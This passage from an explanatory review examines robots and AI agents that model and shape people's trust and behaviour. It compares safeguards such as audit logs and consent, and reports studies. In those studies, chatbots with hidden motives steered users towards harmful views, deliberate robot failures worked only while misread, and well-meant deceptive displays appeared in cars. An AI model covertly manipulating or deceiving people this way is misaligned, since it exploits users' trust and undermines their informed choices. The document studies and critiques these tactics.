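A robot can still influence people when its model ignores that influence. Carroll and colleagues compare ignoring it to trying to make an algorithm fair by hiding people's race or sex from the algorithm. The table-carrying robot, for instance, taught some people not to give in, although its model didn't include that effect.

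Some influence also protects people. A driver who trusts a partly automated car too much may take over too late, and one who trusts it too little may interfere when it is driving safely. A robot that detects and corrects misplaced trust can prevent accidents.

These are good reasons to model the robot's effects on people and to accept some of them, but they don't justify every method. A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. A rescue would probably earn some goodwill even from someone who knew it was meant to encourage help in return. A warning that the robot often drops glasses also passes. Deliberate failures and the single plate don't, because they work only while the person misreads them. Passing the test isn't enough to make an influence acceptable, though, because drivers can know that a merging car is unpredictable and still give way to it,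 while disliking the experience.

### Which safeguards can a planner follow?

Zahedi and colleagues list safeguards for robots that shape people's behaviour: transparency about adaptation, consent and opt-out, minimum necessary influence, bounded action costs and audit logs. They discuss these safeguards in only one sentence and did not test them.

| Safeguard | Can the designer write it into the planner? | Does it depend on an accurate model of the person? |
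|---|---|---|
| Bounded action costs | Yes, as a limit on the total | No |
| Minimum necessary influence | Yes, as a penalty or limit on predicted change | Yes |
| Opt-out | Yes, as a switch to a fixed rule | No |
| Consent | No, someone has to ask | Yes, if people are to know what they are agreeing to |
| Transparency | Partly, by rewarding predictable behaviour | Yes, if the robot is to predict how informed people will react |
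| Audit logs | Yes, by saving the planner's calculations | Only for judging the real effect |

A limit on total action costs is the easiest to enforce. With rescues and signals at 15 points each, a limit of 60 allows four in total. But this restricts the robot's effort rather than its effect on the person, and a robot can influence someone by doing less, as the robot that brought one plate instead of two did.

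Minimum necessary influence addresses the effect directly, but the robot can only limit the change that its model predicts. In the toy model, a rescue at a belief of 0.5 raises the chance of high willingness by 0.20 compared with ignoring the person. The estimates from the hypothetical 100 people were so imprecise that the real influence could be anywhere between 0.07 and 0.34, so a robot with a limit of 0.25 might exceed it without any sign. Penalising influence can also deter the robot from helping. With two requests to come, the rescue is worth only 0.12 points more than ignoring the person, so a penalty above 0.6 points per unit of influence would make the robot leave them stuck.

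After someone opts out, the robot can stop planning to change them, but its actions will still affect them. It therefore needs a fixed rule to follow, such as always helping, which worked well in the token game.

Consent is harder to obtain properly. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which examines informed consent with social robots, cites a robot that got people to assist it for nearly 30 per cent longer by drawing on their cultural background. People who agree to work with such a robot may not foresee how strongly they will respond. Asking them again later only partly solves this, because the robot may already have changed what they want, and they may ask to stay that way. Other people never get to choose, such as the driver that Mun and colleagues' car merges in front of.

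Transparency can conflict with influence. In the final user study of *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), robots could maintain their influence over people who found them hard to anticipate. A planner like that of Mun and colleagues can give up some of this influence to be more predictable, but predictable driving doesn't reveal that the car is adapting to people. People who know this may behave differently from the uninformed people whose data trained the model.

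An audit log could record the robot's belief, the action it chose, and the action it would have chosen if it had ignored the gain from changing the person. In the toy problem with two requests to come, the two actions differ at a belief of 0.5, so an auditor would see that the robot made the rescue to influence the person. The log would show the planner's reasons correctly even if the model is wrong about people, but finding out whether the rescue changed anyone would still require data from people.

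### What happens when people find out?

People often don't notice on their own that they are being influenced. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested conversational AI agents with hidden motives. In financial scenarios, 79 to 87 per cent of participants found the manipulative agents helpful, and only 13 to 29 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

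Telling people during an interaction that they are being manipulated can help protect them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice while it secretly steered them towards a harmful view. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them began to see labels on manipulative replies that explained the tactic and the hidden aim. Beliefs moved towards the chatbot's goal by 3.3 points out of 100 with the labels and 15.3 without them. The labels came from the chatbot's own plan. The researchers had also tried using a language model to identify tactics from the conversation alone, but it hardly agreed with human annotators. This is a good reason to log a robot's plans instead of inferring its aims from its behaviour.

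After the conversation, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim. Both groups then rated the advice lower than before and trusted AI assistants in general less than at the start of the study. The design can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the revelation, but in either case one manipulative system reduced trust in others.

Warning people that a machine's signals may be false can also reduce their trust in accurate signals. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (Liu, Sun and Tian, 2025), 24 people turned left across the path of an automated car in a virtual-reality simulator. A display on the car indicated whether the car would go first or give way. The researchers told half the drivers beforehand that the display might be false. When it was always accurate, these drivers rated their trust in it at 5.2 out of 10, compared with 8.3 for the others.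 The warned drivers also took longer to get through the junction than they did with no display.

Among the drivers who had no warning, the average gap between the two cars was 2.80 seconds without a display, 3.27 with a truthful one, and 3.40 with one that could deceive them for safety. The truthful display thus achieved most of the safety gain, which weakens the case for well-meant deception. These drivers trusted the potentially deceptive display almost as much as the truthful one (8.1), so they probably didn't detect any deception.

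Even playful deception has drawbacks. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), people enjoyed a deceptive handover more than a straightforward one and rated the robot as more competent, but also less reliable, ethical and safe.

None of these experiments involved a robot that planned over someone's trust or willingness to help and then told them it was doing this. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of personalised robots, says that how people react when they recognise manipulation is underexplored, especially in the long term. As a first test, researchers could tell half the players in the token game that the robot rescues people partly to win their help, and see whether those players still help it in return.
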